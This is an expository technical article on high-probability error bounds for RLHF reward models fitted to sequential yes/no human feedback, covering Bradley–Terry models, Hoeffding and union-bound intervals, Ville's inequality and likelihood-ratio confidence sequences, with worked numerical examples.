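# High-probability error bounds for reward models fitted to sequential binary human feedback

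## What is a reward model fitted to yes/no answers, and what would an error bound on it say?

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that scores how good an option is. Its best-known use is in training chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of adjusting a language model to what people want. Developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of the chatbot's answers, then train the chatbot towards answers with high scores. People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot might give, so the reward model has to estimate scores for the rest, and some of those estimates will be wrong. An error bound is a guarantee about how large these errors can be. A high-probability error bound has a failure probability δ, the largest allowed probability that the guarantee is ever wrong.

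*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a data set of human feedback on several language models. A person sees two answers to a prompt asking whether the chatbot knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers it. Asking which of two answers is better is a comparison, and the reply is a single bit. The person could also have looked at one answer alone and replied yes or no to "is this safe?", which is an absolute judgement. Neither reply contains a score, so the reward model has to infer a scale from many such bits.

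### From bits to a fitted reward

The usual link between scores and bits is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two answers, and r for the person's true reward function, which nobody observes. Then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two answers have equal reward, each wins half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, by 2 wins 88 percent, and by 5 wins about 99.3 percent. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, which fixes the unit of reward.

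The same formula applies to absolute judgements. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) model the reply to a safety question as a yes with probability σ(g − b), where g is the option's harmlessness score and b is the required threshold. This is the probability that the option beats an imaginary rival with score b. The mathematics of comparisons therefore carries over to absolute judgements, with one side of the comparison held fixed.

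To fit a reward model, the learner needs a measure of how badly a candidate explains the replies. The standard one is the log-loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the candidate gave to the reply that actually came. A candidate that gave the reply probability 0.9 pays 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 pays 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 pays 2.30. Adding up over all t replies gives the total

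L(f) = −Σ log P_f(reply s | question s), summed over s = 1, …, t,

and the maximum-likelihood estimate is the candidate f with the smallest total. If the person compares the same two answers ten times and A wins seven, the estimate puts A ahead by log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, the lead at which the predicted and the observed frequency agree.

With many prompts and answers, the candidates need some common structure. The simplest is a linear reward, r(x, A) = ⟨θ, φ(x, A)⟩. The feature vector φ(x, A) is a list of numbers that describes the prompt and the answer, and θ is an unknown list of weights of the same length. For chatbots, the features usually come from inside the language model; Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The reward difference is then ⟨θ, z⟩ with z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B), so finding θ is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

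*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) replaces the linear form with an arbitrary class F of reward functions and uses the member of F with the smallest total log-loss as the estimate. This is closer to practice, where developers replace a language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, then train the whole network, including its features, on the same loss.

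### Only differences can be learned

Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the difference between two rewards, since (r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The answer probabilities and the log-loss therefore stay the same, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish r from r + c. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt x also leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the person only compares answers to the same prompt, we can learn from the data that the Ramaphosa answer's reward is 2 higher than the Zuma answer's, but not whether the Ramaphosa answer is better than a good answer to a question about cooking. This does little harm when training a chatbot, because the same paper proves that two reward functions that differ in this way lead to the same optimal policy (the rule by which the chatbot picks its answers).

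In the linear case, the ambiguity is in the weight vector θ. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives the example of two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the first weight never enters the loss. When every option has its own weight, requiring the weights to sum to zero prevents them from all being shifted by the same amount. Absolute judgements also prevent this, because each reward is compared with a fixed threshold b.

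If people always picked the better answer, doubling every reward would change none of their choices, and comparisons would reveal little about the rewards beyond their order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind are more informative than noiseless ones, because the frequency of mistakes reveals how far apart two options are. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Any bound on the size of a reward difference therefore rests on an assumption about how people err. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right. The order is enough to pick the best of several known answers, but when outcomes are uncertain, weighing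 a good chance of one against a small chance of another also requires knowing how far apart their rewards are.

### Four statements under one name

Researchers use "error bound" for at least four different statements. Suppose the Ramaphosa answer's true lead is 2 and the fitted model estimates it as 1.5.

A bound on the parameter limits the distance between the fitted θ̂ and the true θ*. Zhu and colleagues prove one for a data set of n comparisons and d features. Leaving out a regularising term, it is

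‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where C is a universal constant and γ is a number that shrinks exponentially as the allowed size of the rewards grows. The subscript Σ matters more than it seems to. The squared length of a vector v in this norm is the average of ⟨v, z⟩² over the pairs in the data, so the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward differences *on the pairs that the person judged*. It can be tiny while θ̂ is badly off in a direction that no question touched. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a bound of the same shape, with the curvature constant κ (one over the smallest slope of σ) as its leading factor.

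A bound on answer probabilities limits the gap between σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, which is 0.06 here. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for choosing which answers to show people, uses upper and lower limits on the probability that one answer beats another. Such limits follow easily from the log-loss, which itself scores probabilities, but they barely distinguish between large leads, because leads of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 99.3 and 99.9 percent.

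A bound on the reward difference of one pair directly limits the gap between 1.5 and 2. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a strong version. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference is smaller than the fitted difference plus a margin that depends on the pair, simultaneously for all T steps, all prompts and all pairs of answers. Since this also holds with A and B swapped, it bounds the true difference from above and below.

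Finally, an error bound can apply to the value of the resulting policy, limiting how much true reward the chatbot loses, on average over prompts, by giving the answers the fitted model favours instead of the best ones. In the example it loses nothing, because the same answer wins whether its lead is 1.5 or 2. But Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible answers in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expectation, for any number of comparisons above one. This happens because answers that rarely appear in the data can have fitted rewards that are far too high, and the policy will choose them. A cautious policy, which ranks answers by the lower end of what the data allow, loses at most a multiple of log(1/δ)/√n on the same problem. In sequential settings, researchers often add up the loss over all rounds and call the sum regret. *When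 Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) does this with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

The pairwise statement is the strongest of these if it holds for every pair with the same small error ε, because it then implies the others. The probabilities are off by at most ε/4, since the slope of σ is at most 1/4. The root-mean-square error is at most ε. The policy also loses at most ε, because the fitted model scores the chosen answer at least as high as the truly best one, and the true difference between the two is within ε of the fitted difference. The other bounds don't imply the pairwise one without further conditions on which questions the learner asked.

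### What δ covers

Suppose δ is 0.05 and a developer repeats the whole procedure many times, from the first question to the last fit, with fresh replies each time. The bound fails in at most 5 percent of the runs. This is a property of the procedure, and it does not mean that the bound has a 95 percent probability of holding in the one run the developer has carried out. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a deliberately silly rule, which starts by drawing two numbers from a continuous population. If the first is larger, the rule gives the whole number line as the interval for the population mean; otherwise it gives an empty interval. The rule is right half the time, yet anyone who sees the interval knows whether it contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who founded the theory of confidence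 intervals, also denied that the stated probability applies to an interval computed from a sample already drawn.

A probability about this particular run requires a prior distribution, which adds assumptions about which rewards were plausible to begin with. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes this point. It also makes a more important one for this section, that the stated coverage holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Making δ small barely widens the bound. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues, δ enters through d + log(1/δ), where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.001 widens the bound by less than 0.05 percent.

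### When earlier answers decide the next question

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates offline RLHF, which uses an existing data set, from online RLHF, which collects comparisons adaptively. Online learning is sequential because the learner uses the replies so far to decide what to ask next. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) updated a reward model after every 64 prompts and used its uncertainty to pick the next pairs of answers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, they matched an offline method that had 200,000. The choices came from a simulator based on a Bradley–Terry model, not from people, so they fitted that model by construction.

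When earlier replies determine which questions are asked next, the data are no longer independent draws, and familiar statistics can be biased. Suppose a person says yes to some question with probability 1/2 every time. The learner asks once, and asks a second time only if the first reply was yes. The share of yes replies is then 0 with probability 1/2, one half with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. Its average is 0.375, although no single reply was biased. This happens because a first no ends the questioning and leaves the share at 0, while a first yes leads to a second question that may lower the share.

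Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculate the size of this effect for UCB1, a standard rule that always tries the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Unless an option is the sole best, its bias measured in standard errors shrinks only like 1/√(log T) after T rounds, an expression that equals 0.38 at a thousand rounds and 0.27 at a million. The bias is much smaller for a sole best option, and for options that tie for best, its main effect cancels in two-sided tests. *Semi-parametric inference based on adaptively collected data* (2023) reports a simulation with adaptively collected data in which standard confidence intervals covered the true value consistently less often than they should.

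A guarantee for the sequential setting therefore has to hold whatever rule picks the questions, and preferably at every moment, since the learner acts on the fit throughout. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove such a guarantee. They keep all candidates whose total log-loss exceeds the smallest by at most a given amount, the radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true reward function is in this set at all times at once. The error on a given pair is then at most the set's width, which is the largest disagreement between its members about that pair. Proofs of such results use martingales, random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, equals their present value.

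### The standing assumptions

*Realizability* means that the true answer probabilities belong to the class of candidates. Here, people's replies must follow σ of a reward difference, and the reward function behind them must be one the learner considers. This condition is demanding for linear rewards. Zhu and colleagues hold the features fixed and let only θ vary, but they note that OpenAI could also adjust the features when training its InstructGPT model.

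Ben Yahmed and colleagues require every candidate's rewards to lie between −S and S. In linear models, limiting the lengths of θ and φ also bounds the rewards. Without a bound, there may be no best finite estimate. For example, if A wins ten out of ten comparisons, every increase in A's lead lowers the log-loss. The learner must also know the value of S, because the formula for the radius contains the factor 2S + 1.

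*When Greedy Sampling Explores* states the usual condition that, given the prompt and the two answers, the reply is independent of everything that came before. The past can therefore affect a reply only through the question, which the learner may choose by any rule, as in the example where the second question is asked only after a yes. The condition excludes a person whose standards drift during the session, for example because they get tired or because a very bad answer a minute ago makes the next one look good.

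## How can a bound hold at every moment while answers keep arriving?

The simplest sequential problem has one pair of answers, A and B, and one unknown, the probability p that A beats B. Suppose a developer has asked for this comparison 100 times and A has won 70 times. The maximum-likelihood estimate of p is 0.70. How far p can be from 0.70, at δ = 0.05, depends on whether the developer fixed the number 100 in advance or watched the count and could have stopped at any time, which can't be determined from the replies.

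### Three intervals for one pair

When the number of replies t is fixed in advance, the standard tool is Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. Under this inequality, the average of t independent yes/no replies differs from p by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2tε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the interval's half-width, √(log(2/δ)/(2t)). For the 100 replies, the half-width is √(3.69/200) ≈ 0.136, so the interval runs from 0.564 to 0.836.

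A developer who wants a valid interval after every reply can use a union bound over time, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. The developer assigns the interval at time t a failure probability of, for example, δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ, and all the intervals hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. At t = 100, δ_t is about three in a million. The half-width grows to √(13.40/200) ≈ 0.259, so the interval runs from 0.441 to 0.959.

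The other way to get a bound that holds at every moment uses a likelihood ratio, the probability one model assigns to the answers divided by the probability another assigns to them. Each value of p assigns the 100 answers the probability p^70·(1 − p)^30. The developer averages this probability over all values of p from 0 to 1 with equal weight (a uniform prior), then discards every p for which the average is more than 1/δ = 20 times the probability under p. The remaining values run from 0.543 to 0.831. The proof that this method works follows.

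The table also gives each interval in log-odds, which are the reward differences.

| Interval | When it holds | Probability that A wins | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | at 100 replies, fixed in advance | 0.564 to 0.836 | 0.26 to 1.63 |
| Hoeffding with a union bound over time | at every moment | 0.441 to 0.959 | −0.24 to 3.15 |
| Likelihood ratio with a uniform prior | at every moment | 0.543 to 0.831 | 0.17 to 1.59 |

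After A wins 70 of 100 comparisons, the union-bound interval for its lead still includes zero, so it doesn't establish a winner, while the likelihood-ratio interval excludes zero. If A won 70 percent of the time throughout, the likelihood-ratio interval would rule out a tie at 60 replies and the union-bound interval at about 183.

The likelihood-ratio interval is about one and a half times as wide as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities for a number of replies fixed in advance and runs from about 0.60 to 0.79. This ratio is a fairer estimate of how much validity at every moment widens the interval here than a comparison with the fixed-time Hoeffding interval. The likelihood-ratio interval is only 6 percent wider than the Hoeffding interval, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose.

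### Why repeated looking breaks the fixed-time interval

A fixed-time interval limits the probability of error at only one moment, so each further look adds another chance of error. If an interval has exactly a 5 percent chance of missing the true value at any given moment, looking at it after 100 replies and again after 200 gives an 8.3 percent chance of at least one miss, by the usual normal approximation. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance is 19 percent.

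In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) study fixed-time intervals that contain the observed frequency and shrink at the usual rate of 1/√t. They prove that for p = 1/2 and small enough δ, the probability that such intervals contain p at all times is zero. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that when p = 1/2, the observed frequency keeps returning to distances of about √(log log t/(2t)) from p. Because log log t grows without limit, these distances eventually exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√t. A developer who keeps asking until the interval excludes 1/2 will therefore eventually declare a winner between two equally good answers.

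Hoeffding's interval may well fail later. Its half-width is √(log(2/δ)/(2t)), and with δ = 0.05, log log t does not reach log(2/δ) until t = e^40, which is more than 10^17 replies. Single runs can fail much sooner, but Kueffner and colleagues report that they found no case where existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality failed reliably. The inequality is loose enough to hide the mistake. Tighter intervals hide it less well. J. Frey (2010), whom they cite, found that stopping as soon as a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough gives less than the stated confidence for some settings.

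The union bound restores the guarantee, but the width of the intervals depends on how the developer divides δ among the looks. If the developer looks only at 100, 200, 400 replies and so on, the look at 100 gets 6δ/π² ≈ 0.030 of failure probability, and the half-width is 0.145, enough to name A the winner. However, there is no new interval until reply 200. With this doubling schedule, the width shrinks like √(log log t/t), the best possible rate, compared with √(log t/t) when every reply gets its own interval. But if the developer looks after every reply and halves the failure probability each time, so that δ_t = δ/2^t, the half-width never falls below √(log 2/2) ≈ 0.59, however many replies arrive.

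Even with a good schedule, the union bound is looser than necessary when the looks are close together. The averages at replies 100 and 101 share 100 replies, so if one interval misses the true value, the other almost certainly does too. The union bound still adds their failure probabilities in full, as if the two failures never happened together.

### Ville's inequality

Martingales avoid this double charge. The standard picture of one is a gambler's wealth in a casino where every bet is fair. Let M_0, M_1, M_2, … be a martingale that starts at 1 and is never negative. Ville's inequality states that

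P(M_t ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

The proof is short. Fix a last round T. The gambler quits as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ, and otherwise plays until T. Since all the bets are fair, quitting early can't change the expected final wealth, which is still 1. In the runs where the gambler quit because of the target, the final wealth is at least 1/δ, and in all other runs it is at least 0. Therefore

1 ≥ (1/δ) · P(M reaches 1/δ by round T),

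and the probability is at most δ. This is true for every T, so it remains true as T grows without limit.

For a single time fixed in advance, Markov's inequality gives P(M_t ≥ 1/δ) ≤ δ. Ville's inequality gives the same bound δ on the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ. The proof is loose only when the wealth jumps past 1/δ instead of landing on it, or when a gambler who never reaches the target still has money left. The argument also works if the bets are unfavourable, since the expected final wealth is then at most 1. In that case the wealth is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present value, and the method needs this version later.

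### A forecaster against the truth

To use Ville's inequality, the learner needs a quantity that is a martingale under the true reward function and becomes large under false ones. A forecaster provides it. In each round, the learner picks a question by any rule, which may use all earlier questions and replies. The forecaster then announces a probability q that A will beat B, and only afterwards does the person reply. Write p for the true probability, σ of the true reward difference. After the reply, the learner multiplies M by the probability the forecaster gave to that reply, divided by the probability the truth gave to it. The factor is q/p if A wins and (1 − q)/(1 − p) if B wins. Its expected value, given everything that happened before, is

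p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

So M is a martingale. For example, if p = 0.7 and q = 0.6, the factor is 0.857 with probability 0.7 and 1.333 with probability 0.3, so its average is 1.

The average is 1 however the question was chosen, because the question is fixed before the person replies. This holds even in the earlier example of the biased average, where p is 1/2 and a second question is asked only after a first yes. If the forecaster gives yes a probability of 1/2 on the first reply and, after a yes, 2/3 on the second, then M is 1 after an initial no, 4/3 after two yeses, and 2/3 after a yes and then a no. These outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so M averages exactly 1.

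The argument uses two of the standing assumptions: the reply depends on the past only through the question, and the probability in the denominator is the one that generated the reply. The only condition on the forecaster is that it must predict each reply without using that reply.

For a single pair, an obvious forecast is the share of A's wins so far, which Kueffner and colleagues also consider. Taken literally, it has an awkward flaw. If A wins the first comparison, the forecaster announces probability 1, and B's first win then multiplies M by zero. M stays at zero for good, and the method never rules out anything. The guarantee still holds, but it is worthless. An old remedy is to add one imaginary win for each side, which gives the forecast (wins of A + 1)/(replies so far + 2). Multiplying these forecasts over the whole sequence gives

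70! · 30!/101!,

whatever the order of the replies, and this number is also the average of p^70·(1 − p)^30 over the uniform prior. The interval from 0.543 to 0.831 therefore comes from a forecaster that predicts each reply before seeing it, and Ville's inequality applies.

### From the martingale to a confidence sequence

The learner can't compute M for the truth, because the truth is unknown. But the learner can compute the same ratio for every candidate reward function f in turn, by putting f's probabilities in the denominator. If f is the true one, its ratio ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The learner therefore keeps the candidates whose ratio is at most 1/δ. Taking logarithms, the set at time t is

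C_t = { f : L_t(f) ≤ (the forecaster's total log-loss) + log(1/δ) },

where L_t(f) is the total log-loss of f on the first t replies. The true reward function is in all the sets C_1, C_2, … at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This makes them a confidence sequence, a series of sets, one per time step, that all contain the true model at once with at least this probability. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, state the result in this generality, for any family of models and any way of generating questions. Because the guarantee covers all times together, the learner may also intersect the sets and never readmit a discarded candidate.

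In the example, the best-fitting value, 0.70, has a total log-loss of 61.09, and the forecaster has 63.26. Adding log 20 ≈ 3.00 to the forecaster's log-loss gives a limit of 66.25. A tie, p = 1/2, has a log-loss of 100·log 2 ≈ 69.31, which exceeds the limit, so it is excluded. Equivalently, the forecaster gave the actual replies about 427 times the probability that a tie gave them, and a factor of 20 would have been enough to exclude the tie. The radius, measured from the best-fitting candidate, is 66.25 − 61.09 ≈ 5.17. Of this, 3.00 comes from the failure probability and 2.17 from the forecaster's extra log-loss because p is unknown.

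These figures also show why the likelihood-ratio interval is narrower than the union-bound interval. The union-bound interval, from Hoeffding with δ_t, consists of all p with 2t(p − 0.70)² ≤ log(2/δ_t) = 4.19 + 2·log t. As long as A keeps winning 70 percent of the time, the likelihood-ratio interval consists of all p whose extra log-loss is at most roughly 2.86 + ½·log t. The extra log-loss is never smaller than 2t(p − 0.70)², so this lower limit gives a narrower interval. At 100 replies the limits are 13.40 and 5.17, and the gap keeps growing.

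The stopping rule needs no separate treatment. Kueffner and colleagues prove that a series of sets is right at all times with probability at least 1 − δ exactly when it is right with that probability at every stopping time, meaning any moment the developer chooses using only the data seen so far. The first guarantee implies the second because a miss at the chosen moment is a miss at some moment. The converse follows from the rule that stops at the first miss. If this rule stops at a miss with probability at most δ, then the probability of any miss is also at most δ.

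They also tested the methods in software verification, where a program samples a random system until it can bound the system's chance of reaching a goal. They compared 20 methods on a range of benchmark systems. On average, the likelihood ratio with a uniform prior needed 1.5 times as many samples as the best method on the same system, Hoeffding's inequality with the 6δ/(π²t²) union bound needed 3.3 times as many, and an earlier published method needed 50 times as many. The samples are transitions of a simulated system, not human judgements, but the statistical task of estimating unknown probabilities while deciding when to stop is the same.

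### Why the hindsight fit breaks the martingale

The forecaster's log-loss determines the limit, and a smaller limit gives a smaller set. The maximum-likelihood estimate has the smallest log-loss of all, but it can't replace the forecaster. Kirschner and colleagues warn that the resulting ratio would no longer be a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality wouldn't apply. In the example, the replacement would reduce the radius from 5.17 to log 20 ≈ 3.00 and shrink the interval to about 0.58 to 0.80, but the inequality wouldn't justify this smaller interval.

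A single reply is enough to see the problem. If A wins, the estimate fitted afterwards gives A's win probability 1, and if B wins, it gives B's win probability 1. The ratio to the truth is therefore 1/p with probability p and 1/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and its expected value is

p · (1/p) + (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 2.

The game is no longer fair, because the gambler's money now doubles on average after one reply. The calculation for the honest forecaster worked because q and 1 − q add up to 1. The hindsight fit assigns probability 1 to whichever reply came, so its probabilities for the two possible replies add up to 2. After two replies about the same pair, the expected ratio is 2.5, and after 100 it is about 13.2. It grows roughly like √(πt/2), whatever the value of p, so no fixed threshold works forever. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a set with radius log(1/δ) will eventually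 exclude the truth.

With more parameters, the inflation is much worse. Suppose the learner asks about a new pair every time and each pair has its own unknown probability. The hindsight fit then overfits by predicting every reply perfectly, and the expected ratio is 2^t after t questions.

Developers nevertheless compute the maximum-likelihood estimate and would like a confidence set centred on it. Later constructions provide one by widening the set to account for choosing the estimate after seeing the replies. For any single candidate fixed in advance, the ratio of its likelihood to that of the true model is a martingale, so a union bound can handle finitely many candidates. If there are infinitely many, the learner can average over them or cover them with a finite list. The other option is to keep predicting each reply before observing it, using the maximum-likelihood estimate from earlier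 replies.

### From Ville to running estimates

Jean Ville named and defined martingales in his thesis, *Étude critique de la notion de collectif*, which he defended in 1939. Sergei Bernstein and Paul Lévy had already proved results that mathematicians now recognise as martingale theorems. Ville was studying Richard von Mises's theory of the "collective", an attempt to base probability on infinite random sequences. *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)* (2009), translated by Glenn Shafer, lists martingales directly after that research.

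Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s used the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses, both fixed before the data arrived. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. Robbins and David Siegmund then developed the two ways of choosing the ratio's numerator when the alternative is unknown. They averaged over a prior in work from 1970 and used running estimates in a 1972 paper on stopping rules. *Herbert Robbins and sequential analysis* (Siegmund, 2003) reviews this research up to about 1980. In 2020, Larry Wasserman, Aaditya Ramdas and Sivaraman Balakrishnan made the likelihood-ratio approach popular again under the name "universal inference".

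Researchers in sequential decision-making rarely used these sets, although they fit the setting well. Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, suggest that one reason was that nobody had analyzed the sets' size. The guarantee that a set contains the truth does not limit its size, since the set of all candidates also satisfies it. Without such a limit, researchers could not prove that an algorithm using the sets would perform well.

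Their forecaster uses regularised maximum likelihood. Before reply t, it finds the weights θ that minimise the total log-loss on replies 1 to t − 1 plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², and uses the resulting estimate θ̂ to predict reply t. For comparisons with linear rewards, the forecast is σ(⟨θ̂, z⟩), where z is the difference between the new pair's features. The penalty keeps the estimate finite and the forecast away from 0 and 1, which fixes the flaw of the running frequency.

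The forecaster affects only the size of the set, since its shape depends on the log-loss of the candidates. If Reg_t is the forecaster's total log-loss minus that of the true θ*, the set consists of all θ whose total log-loss exceeds that of θ* by at most log(1/δ) + Reg_t. The aim in choosing a forecaster is therefore to keep Reg_t small, which means losing as little as possible in a prediction game against someone who knows θ*. Researchers in online learning, the study of such games, call Reg_t the regret and have good strategies for keeping it small. One of these is the regularised estimate, which they call "follow the regularised leader".

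### Reweighting against poor early estimates

A forecaster that starts with no data predicts poorly at first, and the resulting losses stay in the total however well it predicts later. Giving probability 0.01 to the reply that comes adds 4.6 to the total log-loss, which is more than the log 20 term that accounts for the failure probability. Emmenegger and colleagues reduce the effect of these early losses by giving each reply a weight w between 0 and 1 and raising its likelihood ratio to the power w. The learner must choose w before the reply arrives, using only the question and past data.

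The guarantee holds for any such weights. For w below 1, the function u^w is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of (ratio)^w is at most (the average ratio)^w, which is 1. The weighted product is therefore a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality still applies. A reply with a low weight can still help fit the next estimate, but it counts for less against false candidates because the weight also applies to the candidates in the denominator. If all weights are zero, the weighted product is always 1 and the set never shrinks.

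The weight they propose is

w = (1/L)/(1/L + bias²),

where L is the largest curvature of the log-loss and the bias is the part of the forecaster's error on this question that comes from the penalty, not from chance in the replies. The true bias is unknown, but they prove that its square is at most 2λ‖θ*‖²·⟨z, V⁻¹z⟩. The matrix V adds up μzz⊤ over the earlier questions, plus λ times the identity, and μ is the smallest curvature of the log-loss.

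For yes/no replies, L is 1/4. Suppose feature differences have length 1, θ* has length at most 4 and λ is 1. A question in a direction no earlier question has covered gets weight 4/(4 + 32) ≈ 0.11. The weight is 0.26 after 100 earlier questions in the same direction and 0.70 after 1,000. The weights rise slowly because μ is only 0.018 here. The formula uses the flattest part of σ, where replies give the least information about rewards, even if the real reward differences are small.

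Reweighting matters most for numerical measurements with little noise. Their log-loss is the squared error divided by the noise variance, so a wrong prediction about an unexplored option can produce an arbitrarily large loss. The risk is smaller with yes/no replies because the regularised forecaster assigns probability 1/2 in a direction where it has no data, which limits the loss to log 2 ≈ 0.69.

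### How large the sets can get

Emmenegger and colleagues bound the size for generalised linear models, a family that includes linear rewards with yes/no replies. Let B be the largest possible length of θ, let feature differences have length at most 1, and let κ be the curvature constant, which is 1/μ in this case. For yes/no replies, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ′, at all times, every θ in the set satisfies

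D_t(θ, θ*) ≤ κ·(log(1/δ) + νB² + Γ_t) + 2·log(1/δ′) + 2·Reg_t.

The left-hand side is the total expected excess log-loss of θ relative to the truth, θ*, over all questions so far, plus a small term (ν/2)‖θ − θ*‖² that the proof needs. Γ_t measures how much the questions can reveal and grows like d·log t for d features. δ is the probability that the set does not contain θ*, and δ′ is the probability that the set is larger than stated.

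For the unweighted sets, a second theorem bounds the regret Reg_t by order κ(1 + B²)·d·log t. Together, the two results give the best known worst-case rate for such models, up to constants. But those constants are large, since κ is about 57 for B = 4 and about 2,980 for B = 8.

These constants appear in the analysis of the unweighted set but not in its definition. The learner decides whether to keep a candidate only by comparing its log-loss with the forecaster's, which doesn't require κ or B. If the forecaster predicts well, the set is small regardless of the worst case. By contrast, the radius that Ben Yahmed and colleagues prescribe contains the assumed limit S on the rewards, so a developer who cautiously chooses a large S always gets a larger set. The weighted version uses L, μ and B only to choose the weights, and a bad guess for these constants can't invalidate the guarantee.

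The theory is weaker for the weighted sets than for the unweighted ones. The theorem that shows a benefit from reweighting needs an extra condition on the sequence of questions, which Emmenegger and colleagues say they left out of an earlier version of the paper. Their regret bound for choosing among options with linear payoffs and Gaussian noise also assumes that all weights are 1. It matches an influential 2011 bound by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues except for one additional term, which Emmenegger and colleagues attribute to the missing weights. With weights, the bound they can prove is larger by a factor of up to 1/w, where w is the smallest weight. This factor would be 9 in the example above.

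### The experiments

Emmenegger and colleagues tested the sets inside an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest payoff under any model in the set. They measured regret in payoff, not log-loss, and plotted the median of 10 runs. In the main test, the payoff was the function −(1.4 − 3x)·sin(18x) at 64 values of x between 0 and 1.2. The algorithm assumed only that this function belonged to a flexible class of smooth functions, and it received each payoff with added noise of scale 0.15. They also tested the sets on a standard two-dimensional test function, survival times and count data.

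The likelihood-ratio sets had lower regret than every competitor with a proven guarantee, and did about as well as sets whose radius was set to 2·log(1/δ) without proof. On the main function with Gaussian noise, reweighting made a large difference compared with weights of 1. The results are plotted as curves with no table of final values, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. For count data, both competitors used heuristic radii, so that comparison doesn't show an improvement over another proven method.

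A separate experiment tested coverage by running the algorithm 200 times, with a true function drawn from the assumed class, and recording whether the set contained that function after 15 rounds. The heuristic sets missed it more often than they should have. The likelihood-ratio sets missed it less often than δ allowed, so they were somewhat larger than necessary, but far less so than the older proven sets. Because the experiment checked coverage only at round 15, it doesn't test whether the bound holds at all rounds simultaneously. None of the experiments used yes/no replies.

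## How can one bound cover infinitely many candidate reward models?

The maximum-likelihood estimate can't serve as the forecaster in Ville's inequality, but any candidate fixed before the first question can. If the class of candidates is finite, the learner can apply the inequality to each one separately. The estimate is always one of these candidates, so the resulting bound covers it too.

### A finite list of candidates

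Suppose the learner considers a finite list F of |F| candidates, and write f* for the true reward function. The learner allows each candidate ν a failure probability of δ/|F|. By Ville's inequality, the ratio of ν's likelihood to that of f* ever reaches |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|, and these probabilities add up to δ over the whole list. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L_t(f*) ≤ L_t(ν) + log(|F|/δ) for every ν in F and every t.

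The candidate with the smallest log-loss may change as replies arrive. Since the inequality holds for all candidates at all times, it also holds for whichever one is currently the estimate f̂_t. As Kirschner and colleagues note, this gives a confidence sequence around the estimate:

C_t = { f : L_t(f) ≤ L_t(f̂_t) + log(|F|/δ) }.

The radius, log(|F|/δ), does not depend on the number of replies and grows slowly with the number of candidates, |F|. With δ = 0.05, it is 5.3 for ten candidates, 9.9 for a thousand and 16.8 for a million.

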